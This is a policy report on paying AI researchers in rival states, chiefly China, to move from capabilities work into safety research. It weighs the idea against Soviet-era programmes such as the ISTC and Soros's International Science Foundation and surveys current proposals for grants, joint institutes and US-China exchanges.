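# Funding AI safety research in rival states to draw researchers away from capabilities work

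## What it means to redirect a rival's AI researchers

Funding AI safety research in a rival state is a proposed way to slow dangerous AI development. A foundation or government would pay the rival's AI researchers to work on making AI systems safe instead of making them more powerful. The idea is based on 1990s programs in which Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

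Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company works on making its next model cheaper to train. An American foundation offers to pay her salary for three years if she moves to a university in Beijing and studies whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Both kinds of employer exist. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI among the companies where a safety researcher might look for work. It also lists groups at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that already publish safety research on the most advanced systems.

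She now does capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. The foundation wants her to do safety research, which is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, or to let people test and understand them. The economist Li Gan (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model of an AI company, capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm, and the two compete for the same chips.

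Chinese and American scientists have also agreed on a rough boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, with contributors from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes technical safety research as "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and divides it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures. The engineer's new subject is clearly risk assessment. A funder and a Chinese university could therefore discuss a grant without first having to invent a definition. The word "merely", though, leaves room for work that makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful.

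### Redirection, retention and field-building

Redirection means paying specialists to leave one line of work for another that the funder thinks is less dangerous. For example, a foundation that pays an engineer to do safety research is redirecting them if they would otherwise have kept working on cutting the cost of training AI models.

The same grant would serve a different purpose if the researcher already studied safety at a university in China and a company there had just offered to double her pay. Persuading her to turn the company down would be retention, which means paying specialists to stay in their present post, country or field. It matters which of the three she is paid to stay in, because a grant that only kept her in China would not keep her out of capabilities research if she took the company's job.

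Or suppose that she ignores the foundation, and it instead pays for two new posts at the university, which go to doctoral students who would otherwise have worked on medical imaging. This is field-building, which means adding people and institutions to a research field, whatever they would otherwise have done. It can succeed without anyone leaving a capabilities job. The forum post *AI Safety in China* made an early case for it, proposing that funders overpay Chinese safety researchers and let them tell their friends, so that the field would gain status and, eventually, influence with officials.

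Suppose a foundation pays an engineer to move into safety research, but she was tired of the hours at her company and had already decided to quit, even if that meant taking a university post at half the salary. The company would have lost her anyway, so the grant amounts to field-building, even though the foundation's annual report counts her as a redirected researcher. Such cases are hard to identify because her CV would look the same if the money had changed her mind, and nobody can observe what she would have done without the grant.

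### The Soviet precedent

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind a huge weapons complex whose scientists had fallen into poverty, and American officials feared that some of them would sell their skills to states such as Iran and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* describes five programmes, across the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, through which the United States tried to create civilian work for them. The best known was American participation in the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), a multinational body in Moscow. Its founders wanted to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities", according to the agreement quoted in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The scientists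 mostly stayed where they were, because the treaty text from the National Academies Press places the projects primarily at institutes in Russia and other successor states. The ISTC therefore combined retention with redirection. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credit it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home and at peaceful work, though the wider record is mixed. The comparison with AI rests on the idea that a small number of people again have rare and dangerous know-how. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with a critical core probably in the hundreds. They cite the ISTC as evidence that incentives can work alongside penalties to keep experts out of forbidden research. But the experts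 they discuss would have lost their work because of a treaty, which is close to the Soviet situation, whereas an AI engineer in Beijing today has an employer who wants her to stay.

### Which states are rivals

A rival here is a state that competes with the funder's own for strategic advantage in AI. Russia, Iran and North Korea are rivals of the United States in most other respects, but little of the most advanced capabilities research happens there, so there is little to redirect. The United States and China together account for the majority of global AI advancement, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

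Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped, they think the next contender would probably need a couple of years. Their count of contributors to three Chinese models also suggests how many people a programme aimed at China would need to consider. The technical reports name 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, or 544 in all. Not all of them matter equally, and the lists leave out other companies, but a foundation could at least find out who these people are.

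The term "rival" applies in both directions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of malicious efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. The engineer's story therefore also works in reverse. A foundation in Beijing could offer an engineer at OpenAI a salary to study model safety at Berkeley, for the same reason. If anything, Beijing has the stronger motive, since President Trump maintains that the United States is ahead, and the leader has more frontier work to lose. China already recruits abroad. 80,000 Hours notes that China's K visa has made it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there since October 2025, although the visa does not by itself move them out of capabilities research.

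In this report, "the funding government" means the government of the country the money comes from, and "the host government" means the government of the country where the funded researchers work. If an American foundation funds an engineer in Beijing, the US government is the funding government even though it pays nothing, because it can still forbid the payment. A reader in Washington who finds the offer to the OpenAI engineer alarming has some idea of how the original offer might look to the Chinese government.

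### The argument in four premises

The case for paying the engineer depends on four claims.

1. Money moves researchers. People who would otherwise have done capabilities research accept the offer, and their departure leaves less of that research going on.
2. The new work does not feed capabilities. What they find and learn in safety research does not flow back into making AI more powerful.
3. Both governments permit it, for long enough that the research can happen.
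4. The result is better than other uses of the money.

Money could fail to move researchers in a harmless way: the engineer says no, and the foundation keeps its funds. The awkward case is the one in which she says yes and the company hires somebody else. Replacement is the filling of a departed researcher's post or task by another person, and it is the reason why a count of people who moved can mislead. What a funder wants from redirection is net diversion, meaning the capabilities work that goes undone because of the funding, once one has allowed for replacements. Say that the engineer's grant runs for 36 months and that an equally good successor starts after four. The company has then lost four months of work, and the foundation has paid for 36. (If the successor left another capabilities job to take hers, that employer now has a gap too, and the sum gets more complicated.)

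The university may also use the grant to free its own money for other purposes, which is called budget substitution. If it had already planned to pay for a safety post, it can now spend that money on a project on faster training. With enough budget substitution, net diversion could fall below zero.

Even if the programme drew no researchers away from capabilities work on net, the foundation would have funded three years of safety research. The programme would in effect have become field-building, and a funder might be content with that. But it would need a different justification, because the funder could no longer claim that the money had slowed capabilities work.

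Redirecting researchers could also do harm if their new work advances capabilities. In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This was a nearly ideal case, because the devices make a warhead safer without increasing its yield. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve both its performance and its safety. An unintended gain in capabilities from safety research is called a capability externality. The engineer's skills could also contribute to capabilities, because they are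 dual-use, meaning that they serve both kinds of work. After three years of studying how models fail, she could return to the company a better engineer than when she left.

If safety research funded in a rival state also advances capabilities, the harm depends on who gains. Bucknall and colleagues separate research that advances the whole world's frontier from research that helps a rival catch up with the leader. A funder who fears powerful AI wherever it appears will worry most about the first, while a funding government that wants to stay ahead will worry most about the second. Either could end up paying for the progress it meant to slow. Because of this risk, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting instead. Capability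 gains from safety funding are also hard to spot from outside. Gan points out that inspectors can detect and count computing power but have a harder time telling safety research from capabilities research.

Permission is closer to all or nothing, and either government can refuse or withdraw it. A refusal at the start wastes little more than the time spent drawing up the grant. It is worse if a government first tolerates the programme and then changes its mind. The engineer has already left her job at the company, her foreign salary stops, and she may have to explain to the authorities why she took it. Her most likely next employer is another AI company. Colleagues who saw this happen would hesitate to accept foreign money for safety research. The governments might also allow some forms of funding and forbid others, such as allowing joint conferences but not salaries. It is unclear whether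 the permitted forms would then move anyone out of capabilities work.

These conditions conflict. Hiring away the engineer who is hardest to replace would set the company back the most, which is good for net diversion, but she would also cost the most to hire, and her government would have the most reason to keep her where she is. A junior colleague would be cheaper and attract less notice, but the company could fill the vacancy in weeks.

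Finally, even if the engineer moves, her results stay out of the next model and neither government objects, the programme could still be a poor use of money. The same funds might pay for safety researchers in the funder's own country, for computing power for people already in the field, or for the two doctoral students. *AI Safety in China* gives rough, old guesses of annual pay there: perhaps a few million dollars for a star researcher and around $30,000 for a competent new graduate with machine-learning skills. At three million dollars, one star costs as much as a hundred graduates, so the safety research she does and the capabilities research she gives up would together have to be worth as much as hiring all of them. The comparison should also include doing nothing. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post about offering top researchers large sums to switch to safety, concedes that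 the approach could backfire and leave more people wanting to be the first to build human-level AI.

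## What Western grants did for Soviet scientists

The best evidence on paying a former rival's scientists comes from the former Soviet Union. The ISTC, the multinational centre in Moscow, looked for people with weapons skills, while the International Science Foundation (ISF), which the financier George Soros created in December 1992, looked for productive basic scientists, whether or not they had worked on weapons.

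The grants reached scientists in serious hardship. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Scientific workers soon ranked tenth in average pay among eleven branches of the Russian economy, ahead of only workers in culture and the arts, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons centre and the second largest of Russia's nuclear research centres, killed himself after his employees had gone more than five months without pay, according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars.

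### How the two funders chose and paid people

The ISTC and a sister centre in Ukraine were intergovernmental bodies with more than 12 contributing states. Besides funding its own projects, the ISTC paid participants in a separate American scheme, the Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the payment process in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Participants first submitted paperwork that stated, among other things, whether they had experience with weapons of mass destruction. The ISTC then transferred the money directly to their personal bank accounts, so it bypassed the institute, whose director might have spent it on something else. The weak point was that the funders relied partly on participants' own statements to identify weapons scientists.

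Some scientists disliked the approach. In 1992 the physicist Sergei Kapitsa wrote that singling out Russian nuclear scientists was "an expression of distrust, if not a direct insult" to their community, according to Physics Today. Chinese engineers could easily react the same way to an offer that described their current work as a danger to the world.

Soros mainly feared that Soviet science would collapse. According to Physics Today, he called his $100 million International Science Foundation a "Noah's ark" at its launch. He wanted the money to arrive fast, so the foundation's first programme, in 1993, did without expert review. The economist Ina Ganguli sets out the rules in *Saving Soviet Science*, a 2011 draft of a study she later published. Scientists could apply for $500 in cash, about a year's salary, if they had published at least three articles since 1988 in international journals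 or approved Soviet ones, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and had worked abroad for no more than three months of that year. They also had to sign a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 continuing the research project named in their application. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money. The payments came four months after the announcement, and nobody checked afterwards what the recipients did with their time.

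The ISF also gave $1,000 each to about 2,000 research teams. It chose the team leaders based on the standing of the journals they had published in. A leader could name up to four colleagues to share the money, but not a boss or a close relative.

The ISF later planned more conventional grants, funding about 900 research proposals for $45 million to $50 million, and more than 200 American and European scientists helped to review proposals, according to Webb's *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science*. Soros always regarded the foundation as a stopgap until other donors provided something more permanent. They had not done so about three years after he started it, but he cut it back anyway, according to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*.

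### What the $500 grants changed

The effect of a research grant is hard to measure because funders tend to choose people who would have done well without it. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) uses the ISF's crude eligibility rule to get around this problem. Suppose two physicists in the same city each published two articles in 1992 and one some years earlier. The physicist whose earlier article came out in 1988 qualified for $500, while the one whose article came out in 1987 got nothing. That difference has very little to do with talent or ambition, so if physicists just above the cutoff are more likely than those just below it to be doing research years later, the money is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

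The programme gave grants to over 28,000 scientists. Ganguli found that, for scientists near the cutoff, a grant more than doubled the number of articles they published and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. These effects were long-lasting. A later summary, *History Offers Way Forward for Ukrainian Scientific System* (Ganguli, Rose and colleagues, 2023), reports that scientists who did not receive grants were 40% less likely than recipients to be doing research ten years later.

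The 2011 draft has more detail, though its figures are preliminary. About half of the scientists who just missed the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and Ganguli estimated that a grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. (That would put recipients at around 90% and make the others about 44% less likely to be in research, close to the figure in the later summary.) From 1994 to 2002, a scientist just below the cutoff published about 3.5 articles, and a grant added about 4.8 more. Ganguli put the cost at roughly $100 per extra article.

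The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. Many eligible scientists never applied and the surviving records are incomplete, so a scientist just above the cutoff was only 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than one just below it. To estimate the effect of receiving a grant, Ganguli had to multiply the difference between the two groups by about 6.6, which also multiplied any error in that difference. A more conservative comparison, which counts everyone who was eligible whether or not they took the money, gives an increase of about 20% a year in the publication rate.

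Ganguli suggests that one year's pay mattered for so long because it got scientists through the worst of the crisis and kept them in touch with other researchers until conditions improved. They may also have taken the award as a sign that more foreign funding was coming.

All of this is evidence on retention, because the applicants promised to continue the research they were already doing. The closest equivalent in AI would be a grant that let the engineer in Beijing keep making models cheaper to train, which is the opposite of what the foundation wants from her. Since the ISF asked nobody to change subject, its records can't show how many scientists would have switched for $500.

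The alternative to research was also unusually bad. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that in 1992 and 1993, ten scientists left for other work inside Russia for each one who emigrated. Schweitzer writes in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that tens of thousands of people left the weapons laboratories to try to make a living in the cities as traders and handymen. The $500 therefore probably let many recipients turn down work they had never wanted. A redirection grant, by contrast, has to persuade capabilities researchers to give up work they may well enjoy.

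In the draft, Ganguli found that the grants had no effect on whether Moscow scientists stayed in science, but a large effect elsewhere. Jobs outside science paid more in Moscow, and scientists there could find other funders more easily, so grants may have less effect when people have better options.

A $500 grant could have reduced emigration, because it would feed a physicist for a year, or increased it, because it would also buy a plane ticket. Ganguli found no significant effect overall, but among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, the grant reduced the rate of emigration by 32 percentage points. Moscow had the main international airport and most of the embassies, so leaving was easier and there was more emigration for a grant to prevent. The team grants seem to have helped some leaders emigrate, probably because productive scientists are more attractive to foreign universities.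 These results also come from the draft, and they are much less solid than the finding that grants kept people in science.

A funder worried about weapons would want to know what the scientists who stopped publishing went on to do, and publication records are little help with that. Ganguli counted people as having stayed in science if they published anything at all, and as having emigrated if one of their articles gave a foreign address. A chemist who moved to Boston and kept publishing therefore counted as having stayed in science. One who stopped publishing because he had joined a secret weapons programme would look the same as one who had opened a shop.

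### The survey of Russian scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked about weapons more directly. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that one-fifth of them said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. In her 2004 lecture, Ball said that 12% of the scientists who had received a Western grant were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of those who had not.

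The Wilson Center's summary of the lecture gives an overall figure of 21%, but half of the respondents had received Western grants, so the combined figure for the two groups should be about 18.5%. Both numbers are close to the one-fifth in the journal article. The 21% may be an estimate for Russian scientists in general, who may have had fewer Western grants than the people in the sample. The figures would match if about 31% of Russian scientists had one. This explanation is a guess, but the comparison between 12% and 25% does not depend on it.

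The grants may not explain why recipients were half as likely as other scientists to be willing to go, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. A chemist who applies to an American funder probably speaks some English, has colleagues abroad and feels reasonably friendly towards the West, all of which make a job in Pyongyang less appealing with or without a grant. This is selection bias, which Ganguli could avoid by using the ISF's cutoff. A fairer comparison here would be between recipients and unsuccessful applicants, who also wanted Western money. Unsuccessful applicants made up 12% of the sample, but the 25% figure combines them with the 38% who had never applied.

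In the survey, Western grant recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, according to the Wilson Center, so the ability to win grants does not fully explain the gap. The gap could still reflect differences between scientists who sought Western funding and those who did not.

The survey's sponsor is another reason to treat the results with caution. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own support for Russian science, and Ball concluded that "the programs work" and should continue to receive adequate funding. She may well have been right, but a scientist who hopes for another Western grant and knows or suspects who is behind the questionnaire has an obvious reason to say he would never work in Iran.

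The Ministry of Atomic Energy also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample leaves out many of the nuclear weapons scientists whom Western governments worried about most. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but they all worked outside the ministry's institutes, and pay and security rules may have been different inside.

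Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far, so the number who said they would "consider" a move was probably far larger than the number who ever made one. This makes it harder to credit the grants with preventing sales, since most of the scientists without grants did not sell anything either. Surveys would probably also overstate how well an AI redirection programme would work. Engineers in Beijing might say that they would like to work on safety, then stay where they are when a real offer comes with lower pay.

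In the survey, 61% of respondents agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work. However, they were describing Russian scientists in general, and military work was disappearing anyway, which made it easier to move people to civilian research. Dezhina and Graham note that defence accounted for about three-quarters of Soviet research and development and quickly lost support after 1991.

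### The audit of the payroll

Even a programme aimed at weapons scientists can end up paying other people. GAO audited the Energy Department's IPP, not the ISTC's own projects, but the two had the same purpose. The department said it had supplemented the pay of over 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. The auditors obtained full payment information for 97 projects with about 6,450 participants, more than half of whom had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A few may have kept quiet about secret work, but about 972 of the 6,450, or 15%, were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union broke up, too young to have helped build its weapons. The auditors did not choose the projects at random, so the shares for the whole programme could differ somewhat.

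Officials at ten of the institutes, in Russia and Ukraine, told GAO that the money helped them keep their facilities running and recruit and retain young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated. Directors who wanted their institutes to survive would naturally have used the money this way. But the programme, which the American government had meant to redirect old weapons scientists, had partly become field-building and perhaps also a substitute for the institutes' regular budgets.

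GAO had already criticised the programme in 1999 because its officials knew too little about the participants. Congress then banned using later funds to supplement the pay of scientists with no background in weapons work, and the department introduced a better system for classifying people's experience. Despite these changes, the 2007 audit found the pattern described above.

The figures for jobs were no more reliable. The department counted 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to report them in good faith. In one case it claimed 350 jobs, while officials at the institute told GAO that only 160 people had worked there, most of them part-time, though they could not account for jobs at other institutes that had once been involved. A foundation that paid Chinese universities to hire former capabilities researchers would face a similar difficulty, because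 the university would supply the list of names and would also have its own graduates to employ.

The programme also continued after much of the need for it had gone. The Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help. A senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The Energy Department disagreed that it needed to reassess the programme.

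### Soviet conditions and Chinese conditions

The ISF's grants had such a large effect because scientists' salaries had collapsed. The 28,000 grants of $500 cost about $14 million in total. By the old guesses in *AI Safety in China*, a new graduate earns $30,000 a year, which is 60 times an ISF grant before adjusting for inflation. If a star researcher earns $3 million a year, $14 million would pay fewer than five of them for a year. Competition for AI staff has probably pushed salaries up since those guesses were made.

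A bigger budget would help, but only up to a point. Scientists in Moscow were poor by any normal standard, yet the grants had no effect on their careers because they had somewhat better alternatives than scientists in the provinces. An AI engineer in Beijing with a well-paid job in the field she trained for has even better alternatives.

Foreign donors also had little competition in Russia. A former director of the Russian Foundation for Basic Research estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995, according to the foreword to Dezhina and Graham's paper. This kind of scarcity is central to Ganguli's explanation of her results. Earlier studies had found that research grants had negligible effects, but her 2011 draft points out that nearly all of them dealt with rich countries, where a scientist who loses one grant can usually find another. She concludes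 that funding has high returns where it is scarce relative to the number of trained people.

Chinese capabilities research does not fit that description, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI can all pay for the engineers a foundation would want to fund. If a foundation made one of them an attractive offer, her company could raise her salary or, if she left anyway, afford to look for a replacement. In this respect China is closer to the Russia that GAO studied in 2007 than to the Russia of 1993. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that as Russia's nuclear industry recovered, its scientists lost political influence, and Moscow left the ISTC with little regret.

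Ganguli's conclusion might apply better to safety research in China. If more people there want to study AI safety than can find paid posts, a modest grant could keep one of them in the field, much as $500 kept a physicist in physics. But it would not draw anyone away from capabilities work.

China most resembles the Soviet case in how easily a funder could identify the right people. The ISF used publication lists, and governments that were worried about nuclear weapons could start with the ten closed cities at the core of the Soviet nuclear complex. For AI, a funder could check whether an applicant had done capabilities research against the 544 names in the Chinese companies' technical reports. This would be better than relying on an application form, although the companies could stop printing the names if foreign recruiters began to use them.

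The two groups also change differently over time. The number of people working in Russian research and development fell by more than half between 1990 and 1999, according to Dezhina and Graham, and the share of researchers under 30 shrank as well. Western funders were therefore paying an ageing, shrinking group that needed less help as the economy recovered. Chinese universities, however, produce new machine-learning graduates every year. A list of the most important capabilities researchers would be out of date before a three-year grant ended, and the foundation would have to keep adding people for as long as the companies kept hiring.

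## The proposals: grants, joint institutes and exchanges

People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety have mostly proposed grants, joint institutes and exchanges, which are gentler than the Soviet programmes. For the engineer in Beijing, these would differ mainly in how much she would have to give up.

If a researcher who makes models cheaper to train at a Beijing company took a grant from a foundation or government, she would leave the company for a university and normally publish her results, so her old employer could read them for free. If she joined an institute funded by several governments, she might also have to leave Beijing, and the founding agreement would settle who owned her work. In an exchange, she would keep her job. She would take a paid trip to Singapore, spend three days comparing testing methods with American researchers, and return to her capabilities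 work the following week.

### Grants

Anthony De Luca-Baratta suggests in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* that Washington and Beijing jointly commit to funding AI safety grants, each in its own country. They would hold a conference every year, and researchers and officials would cooperate informally in between. The money would go to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Policymakers would consult experts and set priorities, but scientists would have wide freedom in how to pursue them.

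Under this plan, no money would pass between the United States and China. This avoids a political difficulty, because engineers would not have to explain a foreign salary. But Washington could not choose whom Beijing paid, and it would struggle to tell a new Chinese grant from an existing research budget that had been renamed. De Luca-Baratta points out that researchers discuss most alignment work in scientific journals, and that solutions to safety problems tend not to be classified or proprietary. In practice, everyone could use the results, including the companies that build the models.

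A more ambitious plan came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. Participants at the September 2024 meeting in Venice included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to support research through "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds".

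Verification here means checking claims about an AI system's safety. Suppose a Chinese company tells American officials that its new model refused to help design a pathogen in all of 1,000 tests. The funds would pay for methods that let the Americans confirm this without seeing the model's details, which the company would want to keep secret. Later, states might use similar methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs, perhaps with mechanisms built into the chips. Cryptographers and chip designers would do much of this work, and many of them have never trained an advanced model, so a grant that drew them into AI safety would be field-building.

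The scientists wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay for the research so that it would be independent and credible, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). If Beijing contributed, the engineer could also take the fund's money without being on a rival's payroll. But Beijing would then expect a say in who got the grants, and it would be unlikely to approve grants for its own companies' best people.

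Versions of the statement differ on how large the funds should be. The archived text says that they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has them eventually reaching a third of it. Chinese experts had discussed minimum funding levels for safety research by the spring of 2024, before the Venice meeting, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

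The number of researchers redirected would depend heavily on the wording. If the share were a third, the funds would have one dollar for every three that the world spent on AI research and development, and there are probably far too few safety researchers to spend that much. The funds would have to recruit capabilities researchers, and could afford to match their salaries. At that size, the Venice proposal would probably redirect many researchers, although the statement does not mention this as a goal. A "significant fraction" could be almost any amount. The statement is also not binding and does not set each country's contribution.

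### A joint institute

De Luca-Baratta's stronger option is an International AI Safety Institute, which the United States and China would jointly fund and staff with top researchers from around the world. His model is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972, while American forces were fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. IIASA still researches subjects such as biodiversity and migration.

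IIASA is a very different precedent from the ISTC. It brought scientists from the two blocs together to improve relations between East and West, and a Soviet ecologist who went there was not leaving a weapons programme.

The usual worry about a joint institute is spying. De Luca-Baratta replies that IIASA did only non-secret research, so espionage and theft never became major problems there, and he expects an AI safety institute to be similar. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because IIASA studied subjects such as migration, on which the superpowers were not competing. Researchers at an AI safety institute would want to study the most advanced models, and an American company might well refuse to give the Chinese half of the staff access to its own. The institute could study published models instead, but these would be some way behind the ones people worry about most.

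The engineer could apply for a job there, but the institute would presumably look for people with a record in alignment, and she has spent her career cutting training costs. A selection committee that wanted good safety research would prefer a Peking University professor who already does it. To draw people away from capabilities work, the two governments would have to tell the committee to favour applicants from capabilities teams, which would give each government a reason to poach the other's researchers.

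A smaller institute already exists on the Chinese side. Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) attended the launch. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Its leaders want to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers as residents, and they named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. A foreign foundation could fund one of those students or residents without waiting for two governments to agree. That would be field-building, since a student who goes to London to study safety usually hasn't left a capabilities job to do so.

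### Exchanges

Exchanges are easier to arrange than grants or institutes. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of a dialogue on AI since October 2019, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue. Its most tangible product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, set side by side. Another exchange, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has held five meetings since October 2023, two of them in China.

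Yaqi Li argues in the China Focus essay that these exchanges survived the breakdown of official cooperation because they never needed a government's budget or signature. Climate cooperation, which depended on political leaders, shrank when they lost interest. This is somewhat encouraging for a private foundation that wants to spend money in China, but both governments would find an attempt to hire DeepSeek's engineers much harder to ignore than a meeting about definitions.

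Exchanges go in both directions. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Some of the people in the room may well do capabilities research, but the visit was for discussion and did not require anyone to change jobs.

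The more developed proposals of 2026 are also for some form of exchange. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to share what they had learned about new threats and about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or escaping human control. Private experts would do the same on less sensitive subjects. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. Participants would stay in their jobs, paid by their employers, so the extra cost would be little more than travel and staff time.

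Sheehan also wants to keep bargaining out of these talks. If Chinese officials would do more on safety only in return for American chips, he would have the Americans walk away, because he thinks half-hearted concessions produce poor safety work. Similarly, an engineer who moved to safety only for the money might do the work badly, although her company would still have lost her.

Knight and Singer (2026) argue more broadly, in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, that neither country gains from an unchecked race, because an engineered pathogen or an autonomous cyberattack would be dangerous wherever it started. They say the two countries should cooperate on managing such risks and on safety standards. The aim is again for both countries to handle the technology better, whoever builds it.

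Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) comes closest to the goal of a redirection programme, since its authors, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, want the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. They published it before talks planned for September and proposed five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
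2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, as distinct from commercial competition
3. a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

The list contains no grants or joint institute. The authors argue that safety research is short of time rather than chips, energy or capital, and they want to gain time through agreement. A funder who took this view would have little reason to pay for more safety researchers in China, but might still pay to draw researchers away from capabilities work, since that could also gain time.

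Their fourth proposal deals most directly with who owns the results. American companies would publish their alignment and control research. They think this might be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the techniques into models that people download worldwide. The engineer's company would get safety techniques for free without anyone having to hire her, and she would carry on with her work as before.

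Some of this happened during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue resembles the working group and the channel resembles the red phone, but neither side agreed to slow anything down.

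### Two small organisations and their budgets

Some efforts to connect Chinese and Western researchers have very little money. The two founders of AI Governance Exchange, a project based in Singapore, asked donors on the funding website Manifund for $20,000 and raised $12,365, according to Sun's *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*. The first $5,000 or so was for becoming a legal organisation, including $1,500 for a local director and $500 for a virtual office address. Another $7,000 would cover a month of work in Singapore, and an optional $8,000 would cover the founders' living costs. They were in a hurry because researchers would gather there for a machine-learning conference and an alignment workshop in April 2025, and many Chinese and American researchers cannot easily travel to each other's countries.

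Yuanyuan Sun used to be a machine-learning engineer, and her colleague Jeffery Wang used to do policy research at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They were already living on their savings when they asked for the grant, so it cannot be why they changed direction.

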